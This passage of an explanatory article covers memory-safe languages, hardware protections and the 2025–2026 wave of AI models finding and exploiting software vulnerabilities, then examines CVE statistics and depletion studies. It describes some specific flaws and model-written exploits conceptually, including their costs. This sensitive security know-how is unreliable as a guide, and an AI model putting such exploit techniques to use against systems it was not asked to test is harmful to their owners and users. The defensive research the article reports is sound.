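Even five times 25,000 lines would be less than half a percent of the kernel. Under the decay model, though, the share of new code written in Rust matters more. In February 2026 a reader commenting on LWN (2026) had the impression that this share was about a tenth. If that is right and the rest is as error-prone as before, the number of hidden memory errors would eventually settle only about a tenth lower.

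Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who posts as gregkh (2025), announced the Binder flaw as the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel and said the maintainers had issued 159 others that day for C code. These counts don't show that Rust is safer, because Rust made up so little of the kernel that one flaw in 160 was roughly its share. He also wrote that the flaw could only cause a crash, but OSV's entry rates it as a high-severity threat to confidentiality as well. The flaw is mainly evidence that unsafe code in an otherwise safe program needs expert review.

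### Chrome's old C++

Chrome's developers couldn't wait for vulnerabilities in its large C++ codebase to become rarer as the code aged, because a browser runs scripts from any site its user visits. They first put risky code in sandboxes. Google's *An update on Memory Safety in Chrome* (2021) said that this approach, combined with fuzzing, was reaching its limits. Each sandbox needs its own process, and on phones the extra processes can force the system to close other apps and tabs.

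Google's engineers therefore changed how Chrome uses C++. They introduced MiraclePtr, a replacement for ordinary pointers, to protect against use-after-free errors. It counts the pointers to each block of memory. If the program frees a block while some of those pointers remain, the allocator doesn't reuse the memory until they are gone. In the chat server, the bug would remain, but the attacker's message could not be placed in the freed record, so the old pointer would not lead to data the attacker chose.

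Chrome's engineers guarded against overflows by replacing separate pointers and sizes with "spans", which store both together so that the program can check each access. By July 2026, 97 percent of the C++ written for Chrome itself compiled without warnings about unsafe buffers. The engineers were making the same change in the graphics libraries Chrome depends on.

Google expects this work to bring diminishing returns within a few years, since checks during execution slow the program and the hardened C++ must still run in sandboxes. Most of Chrome is still C++, but the browser now uses Rust to read PNG images, web fonts and data in the common JSON format, all of which come from untrusted sites.

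### Translating C automatically

If a program could translate C into safe Rust, companies wouldn't have to wait for old errors to disappear. Existing translators such as C2Rust can convert large programs, but the result is mostly unsafe Rust that uses raw pointers as the C code did and behaves the same way, including any overflows.

Safe Rust requires information that C code often leaves out. A C function that copies a name might receive two addresses and a number. To translate it into safe Rust, someone has to know whether the number is the size of the buffer or the length of the name, whether the function may keep either address afterwards, and who frees the memory. The answers may be in a comment, elsewhere in the code or only in a programmer's head. In 2024 the US research agency DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation of C to Rust with language models and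 program analysis.

A model can make a plausible guess, but the company also needs to know that the new program does the same job. Proving that would require a precise description of which behaviour to keep. The translator should remove the overflow, for example, but other software may depend on behaviour that looks like a bug.

### Memory tagging and CHERI

Hardware can enforce some memory safety without changes to most C code. Arm's memory tagging gives each 16-byte piece of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. When a program follows a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and can stop the program if they differ. When the program frees a block, the allocator changes its tag so that old pointers no longer match.

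An old pointer still has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching. HWASAN, a similar testing tool that uses 8-bit tags, misses 1 error in 256. An allocator can prevent chance matches in simple overflows by always giving neighbouring blocks different tags. But tagging doesn't protect the "isAdmin" value from the earlier example, because it shares a tag with the 7-byte name before it.

Google's Pixel 8 offered memory tagging to developers in 2023, and in September 2025 Apple released iPhones that keep it on all the time for the kernel and many system programs. Attackers can weaken the protection if they learn the tags through speculative execution. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an attack called TikTag that did this on a Pixel 8 without causing a crash.

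CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI, goes further by replacing each pointer with a capability, which holds an address together with the bounds of the memory the program may reach and what it may do there. The processor checks these limits at every access. A hidden tag marks a genuine capability, and the processor clears the tag if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. In the 24-byte example, the processor would stop the write at the end of the buffer. For temporal errors, the system tracks which memory has been freed, then finds and disables any capabilities that still point there before reusing the space.

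CHERI requires new processors, and programmers have to recompile their software for it and sometimes change the code. Most CHERI hardware so far consists of prototypes and small embedded chips. CHERI is also not designed to stop physical attacks. In an emulator, Schreyer defeated its protections by flipping one or two precisely chosen bits or by making the processor skip a check. Schreyer notes that an attacker might cause such faults remotely with Rowhammer, though an ordinary buffer overflow would not cause them.

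### Cost, skills and safer C++

The most common objection to memory-safe languages is that programmers have to learn new rules, connect new code to old libraries and maintain both. Chrome's engineers partly agree. In 2026 they wrote that developers could not be expected to absorb all the delay of working in a new language, and they started building a central set of Rust tools for them.

On Android, Rust seems to have saved time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and found that Rust ones needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent 25 percent less time in review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote both, which makes the comparison fairer. But teams chose which projects to write in Rust, and new projects may be easier to change than old ones. Unlike a small company starting out with Rust, Google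 had also invested for years in training and tools, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation to help Rust and C++ work together.

One of Miller's slides shows a memory error that a researcher found in the Windows kernel in 2019. Miller, a specialist in preventing such errors, had introduced it three years earlier. This is a counterexample to the argument, which some people make, that the problem is skill and that good programmers can write safe C++. Skill also matters in Rust, whose rules take time to learn. Review times for Rust on Android improved most between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep thinks this was because the team had become more experienced.

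A better argument is that C++ itself can become much safer with less work than a rewrite. In 2024 Google reported that turning on bounds checks in the standard library slowed its C++ server software by only 0.3 percent on average. A company can do this for old code in months, whereas a rewrite may introduce new logic errors. Laramore and colleagues also provide some support. Their best combinations of protections for C covered five of the six kinds of memory error they considered, and those five accounted for 99.8 percent of the CVEs in their sample.

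But those layers usually made C programs much slower than their Rust equivalents. Temporal errors cause most of the difficulty, as bounds checks slow a program only slightly. Miller judged it hard to completely eliminate errors in an object's lifetime, and errors between threads, from C++. Microsoft adds that safe features such as spans are optional, so developers have to choose them every time, which a company will struggle to enforce. Rust is memory-safe by default, and a reviewer can find the exceptions by searching for the word `unsafe`.

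A company with millions of lines of old C++ can therefore protect that code quickly by adding bounds checks, and prevent new temporal errors by writing new components in Rust.

### The January 2026 roadmaps

US agencies began promoting memory-safe languages in 2023, when CISA and its partners asked manufacturers to publish memory-safety roadmaps. In 2024, the White House's cyber director called for wide adoption of these languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That June, CISA and the FBI reported that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages.

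In October 2024 the two agencies wrote that a manufacturer with products in memory-unsafe languages should publish a memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026, and begin with its most exposed code, such as the parts that handle network traffic or encryption. They exempted products whose support would end before 2030. The agencies asked only for a plan, which fits the evidence from Android that a company can improve its security long before it has replaced its old code.

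The guidance was voluntary, so a manufacturer that missed the date faced no fine. Publishing a roadmap also doesn't commit a company to finishing the work. Chrome's engineers published a plan in July 2026 that includes much of what the agencies wanted, such as which code to replace first, but it gives no date by which the browser will stop depending on C++.

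## 2025–2026: AI finds old vulnerabilities in bulk

While software makers were planning how to replace their old C and C++ code, language models became good at finding flaws in it. Chrome's security team began using models in 2023, at first to help its fuzzers reach more code. By 2025 a model could find a serious, previously unknown flaw by reading code, without using any tools. Heelan describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how OpenAI's o3 model found one this way in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free much like the one in the chat server. One connection could free a user's record while another was still using it.

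Models became more useful once they could also run programs and test their own guesses. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the agent found a heap overflow dating from 2003, which attackers could have exploited over a network. Carlini said in a talk, quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, that such overflows are very hard to find and that he had never found one before.

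### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software before others had similar tools. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings from about a month of testing.

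They put each program and its source code in an isolated environment without Internet access, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then reported either no flaw or a flaw with an input that demonstrated it.

The model first rated every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that read raw data from the Internet got a 5. Many copies of the model then worked at once, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each started from a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another copy reviewed the reports and filtered out minor problems.

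### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added code for a feature of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic. If some data goes missing, the feature lets the receiving computer report which later ranges of bytes arrived. The sender keeps a list of the gaps and resends only those. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not its start.

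This was normally harmless. To crash the machine, an attacker needed a start position that was both before the gap and after the last byte received. Such a position could exist because TCP numbers bytes with 32-bit integers that return to zero after the largest value, like hours on a clock, and OpenBSD in effect compared two positions by going the shorter way round. On a 12-hour clock, that rule places 8 before 1 (five hours back) and also after 3 (five hours forward).

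If the start position was about halfway round, the kernel deleted the only gap in its list, then tried to attach a new one to the end. The list was now empty, so the kernel wrote to a null pointer and crashed. An attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

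### A video with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg, a library for reading and writing video, is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. When it decodes the common H.264 format, it divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Each entry is a 16-bit number, and FFmpeg uses the largest, 65,535, to mean "no slice".

Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block as part of that slice and writes outside its buffer. The mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code.

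A frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with three, so a fuzzer that looks for inputs reaching new code gets no feedback as it approaches an error. Someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter has more bits than each table entry.

Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be difficult to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found other important vulnerabilities. FFmpeg's developers fixed three of them in version 8.1.

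The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use such monitors to isolate customers who share a computer. The flaw was in an unsafe operation and let a customer's virtual machine write outside a buffer in the host's memory. The model could probably have used this to crash the host, but it failed to write an exploit that took control.

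### Exploits as well as flaws

Earlier models had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. It also broke into FreeBSD's file server with return-oriented programming, using a chain of 20 code fragments split across several network packets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

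Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more vulnerabilities whose severity the model had rated high or critical. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed with the model's exact severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Anthropic, which sells the model, could publish few details because developers had fully fixed less than 1 percent of the flaws. It did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished findings, so that it can later prove it had them in April.

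### Why the searches favour memory errors

Most of the flaws that the Mythos Preview study describes are memory errors. Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons, roughly in order of importance:

- Developers wrote operating systems, browsers and other critical software in C and C++.
- People have checked this software so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find, which makes them a good test of a model.
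- A tool such as AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically.
- The researchers had experience in exploiting memory errors.

The third reason matters a great deal when a model produces hundreds of reports. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported to Mozilla were real. Anthropic had also chosen memory errors for an earlier search, because a program with a logic error usually keeps running instead of crashing. The security company AISLE also tuned its scanner for memory errors in C and C++. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes giving every file to one of OpenAI's smallest and cheapest models, which let the company scan a thousand files in ten minutes from a laptop.

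A count of AI-discovered flaws by class therefore partly reflects the kinds of flaws researchers asked AI to find and could easily confirm. It does not show that memory errors make up most of the flaws still hidden in software.

### Chrome: 1,072 fixes in two releases

In July 2026 Google reported that it had fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 before.

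Early that year Chrome's security team had built a system that used Gemini, Google's language model, to search the browser's code. The system found the flaw that had survived for more than 13 years. The flaw let an attacker who had already taken over the sandboxed process that displays a web page trick the main browser process into reading files on the user's computer. The team later gave the models a record of every earlier Chrome CVE and every change to the code, and added a second model to criticise the first one's findings.

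Outsiders were using similar tools. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Google changed its reward programme to favour reports of flaws that its own searches were missing.

The 1,072 bugs vary in severity, and Google did not break them down by class. The 13-year-old flaw seems to have involved a missing permission check rather than a memory error, so the searches can find both kinds of bug. Google also kept using its fuzzers, which it considers especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

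### Linux: 948 ways to become administrator

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published the results of a search of the Linux kernel, mainly for privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one run found 948 of these flaws and generated a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

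A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), gives the number at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspicious places in the code | 5,034 |
| Possible vulnerabilities | 2,308 |
| Reproduced on a test system | 1,724 |
| Working privilege-escalation exploits | 1,169 |
| Different flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The exploits worked on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its usual mitigations switched on, including randomised kernel addresses. Writing a successful exploit cost $359 on average. Finding, confirming and patching one flaw cost about $1,280 in all.

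The search covered about 2.8 million lines, or 7 percent of the kernel. If the rest had flaws at the same rate, the whole kernel would contain more than 13,000 of them. The real number is probably much lower, since OpenAI's system concentrated on code that looked vulnerable.

These totals are grouped by what an attacker could gain, so they do not include a count of memory errors. Many of the flaws probably were memory errors, because nearly all of the kernel is written in C, but a mistake in checking permissions can also give an attacker administrator access.

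### Logic bugs

In December 2026 Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which rarely make a program crash. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes the two most successful. In the first, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In the second, it tries to argue informally that the program is correct, and any step it can't justify may point to a bug.

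Anthropic used the second method to test Rust's central guarantee, that a program without unsafe code never accesses invalid memory. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One is a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. It makes an array of arrays containing a number stored on the heap, and takes a reference to one element. Rust's compiler should reject this program, as it rejects the program that frees a name and then prints it. A compiler bug had allowed such programs for more than seven years.

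This barely weakens the case for Rust. A programmer would rarely write those five lines by accident, and once the compiler's developers fix the mistake, every program compiled afterwards is protected again. The finding matters more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain a stranger's code, because the stranger could write such a program on purpose.

Linux faces that second situation with eBPF, a feature that lets programs run inside the kernel. A component called the verifier first checks that each program is safe, and an error there may let through a program that reads or changes kernel memory. Claude found more than 100 flaws in the verifier. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports further findings in Apple's macOS and in Caliptra, an open design for a security component inside chips.

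### A finite stock or a growing supply

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers eventually did. Google similarly argues that each bug it fixes leaves attackers one fewer to use. Both arguments are strongest if old software has few enough vulnerabilities that defenders can eventually fix them all. But if better models keep finding flaws that earlier searches couldn't, each new model gives attackers more vulnerabilities to exploit.

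Two comparisons show what happened when researchers repeated a search with a stronger model.

| Search | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source libraries | Opus 4.6: roughly 250 to 275 lesser crashes, no full takeovers | Mythos Preview: 595 lesser crashes, 10 full takeovers |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 166 flaws for about $514,000 | GPT-6 Cyber, October 2026: 948 flaws for about $1.21 million |

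The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz collection, so fuzzers had already been testing them for years. OpenAI spent more on its second Linux search, but that explains only part of the increase in flaws found. At July's cost per flaw, $1.21 million would have covered finding about 390, so the newer system found 2.4 times as many for the same money. Some of that gain may have come from changes other than the model, or from searching different code.

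On a smaller scale, Lebar (2026) reports in *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in the LLVM compiler. Days later, after trying a new Anthropic model and a new mode of Claude Code, Lebar estimated that the cost per significant bug had fallen to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with a very wide margin of error.

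None of these comparisons shows that undiscovered vulnerabilities are running out. Even if scans began to find fewer flaws, the decline would be hard to interpret. Suppose a program has 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, and each of the first five scans has a 50 percent chance of finding each remaining easy flaw and a 1 percent chance of finding each remaining hard one. Developers fix whatever each scan finds and add no new flaws. The sixth scan uses a stronger model, which finds 90 percent of the remaining easy flaws and 30 percent of the remaining hard ones. The table gives the expected numbers, each rounded separately.

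| Scan | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 745 |
| 2 | 130 | 615 |
| 3 | 67 | 548 |
| 4 | 36 | 512 |
| 5 | 20 | 491 |
| 6 (stronger model) | 157 | 334 |

After five scans, the developers might think they are almost finished, even though nearly half the flaws remain. A scan that finds few flaws is better evidence that few remain if it uses a much stronger model than the earlier scans did. For memory errors, developers can settle whether any remain in a particular piece of code with a machine-written proof like those for the 123 libraries.

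The number of vulnerabilities can also grow without anyone writing an obvious mistake. FFmpeg's error was harmless for seven years until programmers reorganised the surrounding code, and Google warns that a small, unrelated change elsewhere can turn safe code into a vulnerability. A bug that once seemed useless to attackers may also become dangerous when someone finds a new exploitation technique. In a sample of 166 of the Linux exploits, researchers found at least 10 techniques that experts had not known.

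Code that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, and each correct fix reduces it. The comparisons suggest that defenders are still far from removing them all, even in software that experts have examined for decades. When code changes daily, defenders also have to keep developers from adding new flaws. Google says that bulk scans of all of Chrome can't keep up with its developers' changes, so it also has models check each proposed change. In May 2026 these checks blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before release.

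### Finding is faster than fixing

When OpenAI finished its study, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for 43 more. Another 299 were under public discussion. These counts include work by other researchers and developers, so OpenAI was not the only one finding the flaws. Attackers may also be able to find them, and public discussion gives attackers hints before users have a fix.

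OpenAI sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and held back the rest to send gradually. A person still has to check that a generated patch removes the flaw and doesn't break anything else. Google says judging one Chrome report used to take 5 to 30 minutes, or more. At 30 minutes each, 948 reports would occupy one full-time reviewer for about 12 weeks, before any work on the fixes.

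Large companies have struggled too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was racing to fix the weaknesses that Anthropic's model was finding and was having trouble keeping up. It describes a mid-May meeting at which dozens of the company's engineers and managers discussed Project Glasswing.

Small open-source projects have far fewer people. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that maintainers now have more reports to read in the same limited time, and that finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. The programme also covers repairs, and security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits, the security company working with OpenAI, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) hundreds of bugs from the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports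 across 19 projects.

Google has automated more of this work than most organisations. Its models sort incoming reports, propose several fixes, criticise them and write tests. Developers then review the result. Google says it usually takes one or two days to assess a vulnerability, fix it, and test and release the fix.

Even so, a fix may appear in Chrome's public source code weeks before it reaches most users. An attacker can study the change, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the fix yet. Mythos Preview can write exploits from such fixes, and some of its other exploits took only a night. An attacker with a similar model could therefore often attack before the update arrives.

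Google is moving Chrome to a new major version every two weeks and testing twice-weekly security updates. Chrome downloads updates automatically but normally applies them only when it restarts, which many people put off. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself to apply updates when it is running with no windows open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

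## Is software becoming more secure? Measurements from 2005 to 2026

The AI searches of 2026 also changed the public statistics. The totals below are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Year | New CVE records | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to December 5 | 109,348 | +129% |

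The monthly total of vulnerability records rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. Software can't have become four times worse in ten months, and many of the recorded flaws were years old.

### What a CVE count measures

The number of new records depends on how many flaws exist, how well people search for them and how many of the findings they publish:

records = flaws present × share found × share published

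Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Researchers find 4 percent of them in a year and publish three-quarters of those, which makes 30 records. Developers then cut the number of flaws to 500, but researchers with better tools find 20 percent of them in a year and publish nine-tenths of those. The number of new records per year has tripled from 30 to 90, even though the program has half as many flaws.

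Similarly, more people worked on OpenSSL after Heartbleed, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Clark, Frei and colleagues concluded in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), using a decade of data, that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. A dip in the vulnerability count often means that staff were away on holiday, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

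Changes in publishing practice also affect the totals. Linux's developers began issuing their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that they had copied into older versions of the kernel. This raised the world total without making Linux less secure. In 2026, GitHub was publishing a backlog of older advisories. CIS's *Security Stagflation* (2026) puts the growth of GitHub's advisory programme at 449 percent in a year. Vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin (jgamblin, 2026) warned in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that totals could fall well short of his projection once GitHub's backlog ran out or the security company VulnCheck stopped expanding its output.

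The number of CVE records kept climbing. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 59,400 for the year, with a 90 percent chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). It later raised the forecast to about 66,000 (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). If December matches November's daily rate, the year will end near 124,000, above the top of the original range. More records may follow. Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had already helped people identify over ten thousand serious bugs, and not all of them were public.

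Counting only the worst flaws doesn't solve the problem, because sources disagree about whether their share is falling. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical had roughly halved by mid-2026. In Epoch AI's data, the share rose from 8 percent in 2025 to 11 percent in 2026. Epoch AI uses the rating from whoever issued the record, or someone else's rating if the issuer gave none. The two sources may disagree because they use different ratings or starting years.

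The series was already hard to interpret before 2026, but search methods had changed only gradually until then. Comparing 2026 with earlier years mostly measures how much searching has improved.

### Rescorla's test for depletion

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a single release of a program. It has a finite number of flaws, so if people are finding a large share of them, new discoveries should become less frequent.

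Rescorla looked for such a decline in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented in 2004 and published in a journal the following year. He used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and chose programs with at least 20 recorded flaws. He estimated when each flaw first appeared from the release date of the earliest affected version, which gave him 1,391 flaws with usable dates.

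Rescorla followed four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. He then grouped the flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data gave a half-life of about two and a half years. That figure overstates how quickly the flaws were running out, because the study ended before older flaws could be found in the programs released late in it. Rescorla could not rule out that the searching had left the number of remaining flaws practically unchanged.

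This mattered because publishing a flaw also does harm. Attackers learn of it and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, at a cost Rescorla called C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no harm unless a criminal discovers the same flaw, which has some probability *p*. The victims then suffer a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, followed by the public ones. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

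p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would add 20 percent to the harm, *p* has to be above 1/1.2, or 83 percent. In a program with a nearly unlimited supply of flaws, *p* would be close to zero. Rescorla therefore suggested moving some effort from routine bug-finding to faster patching and recovery. His argument is weaker in 2026 because people with similar AI models can search the same code and are more likely to find the same flaws.

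### OpenBSD and Debian

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, whose developers were known for their attention to security. They reasoned that if even this system showed no decline, others probably wouldn't either. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through the system's version history, covering May 1998 to November 2005.

Of these flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. A reliability model, the kind engineers use to predict equipment failures, estimated that 68 percent of the original flaws had been found, which implies that about 42 remained.

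The estimate assumes that later searchers would be no better than earlier ones, but in 2026 Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD dating from 1998. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how many people had searched or how skilled they were, so part of the decline may reflect a loss of interest in searching.

A later study of Debian, a free collection of Linux software, found no decline. In *M-STAR*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported from 2001 to 2016, with a clear upward trend. Because Debian had also grown, from 8,500 packages in 2002 to 52,000 in 2017, they looked separately at a 2013 release. Debian's maintainers mostly limit changes in a stable release to repairs, yet the number of vulnerability reports for this release was still rising in late 2017.

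The web language PHP suggests why. While PHP 5 was the current version in Debian, people reported about 4 vulnerabilities in it per quarter. When PHP 7 arrived, the rate for PHP 5 rose to about 10. Researchers had presumably started examining PHP 7, and 78 of the 93 flaws they found in it were also in PHP 5.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the software differs. OpenBSD's developers had audited their code before the study began and kept looking for flaws afterwards, while Debian includes thousands of packages from separate teams. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* similarly found no significant overall trend in security bugs across another collection of projects, but strong rises or falls in particular projects.

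The data also differed. Ozment and Schechter read the old source code to date each flaw, while Rescorla used a database that often omitted older affected versions. But those omissions make flaws look younger and depletion look faster, so they can't explain why Rescorla found so little depletion. Ozment and Schechter also counted some groups of related flaws as one, which they thought might make OpenBSD look better than it was.

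None of the three studies could distinguish a change in the number of flaws from a change in the effort to find them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

The AI searches come closer to an experiment, because the search effort increased suddenly while most of the code stayed the same. The large number of vulnerabilities they found in Chrome and Linux suggests that many had remained in both after decades of searching by people. Rescorla's doubts look justified for large programs, though a small, carefully maintained system may still have behaved as Ozment and Schechter described.

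Gueye and Mell (2021) found in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* that the mix of vulnerability types barely changed across 118,173 CVEs from 2005 to 2019. Attackers could exploit most of the vulnerabilities over a network, without much difficulty and without logging in. But the study defined types by characteristics like these, not by classes such as buffer overflows. An overflow in a mail server and an SQL injection flaw on a website can have the same characteristics, so one class could have replaced another without changing the result.

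### How long flaws stay in the code

The number of people looking for flaws has less effect on a flaw's age than on the total count. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source C and C++ projects. It uses the age of the lines around each fix to estimate when the flaw entered the code. For 1,171 flaws whose origin was known, the estimated lifetimes were too long by an average of 117 days, and the true average lifetime was 1,248 days.

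The average lifetime of a flaw across all the projects was 1,501 days, or about four years. It was 758 days in Chromium and 2,602 in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, and about 9 percent of the flaws last longer than ten years. Google drew partly on this study when it applied the same halving pattern to ageing code.

The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and Brack's team thought the more likely explanation was that programmers were still adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole grew older. If programmers had been adding fewer flaws, young flaws should have become scarce among the fixes, but they didn't, and the distribution of ages stayed exponential as the average rose.

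The team also looked for an effect of fuzzing, which became common in open-source projects around 2016. They expected the average age of flaws to jump as fuzzers found old ones, then drop as they caught new ones early. They saw neither change in Linux, and memory errors, which fuzzers are best at finding, followed the same trend as other flaws.

The same pattern would be a useful test of the AI searches. The average age of fixed flaws should first rise sharply as developers repair old code. If it then falls well below four years while the searching continues, that will be good evidence that developers are catching new flaws early and that few old ones remain that the models can find.

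### Flaws per million lines

Dividing the number of flaws by the amount of code adjusts for growth in the size of software. If programmers were getting better, this density should fall in new code. Ozment and Schechter found that the code added for each version of OpenBSD had between 0 and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines. They found no significant link between the size of a change and the number of flaws in it.

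In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. In both programs the density of known flaws fell in almost every period, but the density in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend. They concluded that repairs had made the programs more secure, but that current developers were not necessarily writing safer code. At any given time, each million lines of OpenBSD contained on average about 4 flaws that people would later find, compared with about 46 in Firefox.

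Recent versions always look better by this measure, because people have had less time to find their flaws. The Linux search shows how far off such figures can be. The 948 flaws OpenAI found were in 2.8 million lines of code, or about 340 per million. The system had concentrated on suspicious code, but even if the rest of the kernel had no such flaws, the density would be 24 per million. Both figures count only flaws that let a user take over the machine.

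The clearest improvement in new code comes from changing the language, as with Android's move to Rust.

### Prices paid for exploits

The price of a vulnerability can measure how hard it is to find and exploit the next flaw, which counts of reported vulnerabilities miss. If security were improving, prices should rise. Ozment and Schechter thought the cost of finding a vulnerability might be a better measure than the number reported, but the companies buying vulnerabilities kept their prices secret.

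Some brokers later advertised their offers. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to about $3.5 million for browser exploits. Apple doubled its top reward for researchers to $2 million in 2025.

These prices are offers, not records of sales, and they also depend on supply and demand. A government with a larger budget can push up the price of an exploit that is no harder to write. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many. Still, a fivefold rise fits the history of mitigations, which made exploits much harder to write.

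AI may reverse the trend. OpenAI's system wrote Linux exploits for an average of $359 each, though they work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Recorded Future (2026) expects AI to make exploits cheaper for skilled attackers to develop. Prices from 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how hard the same products are to attack in late 2026.

### Zero-days in real attacks

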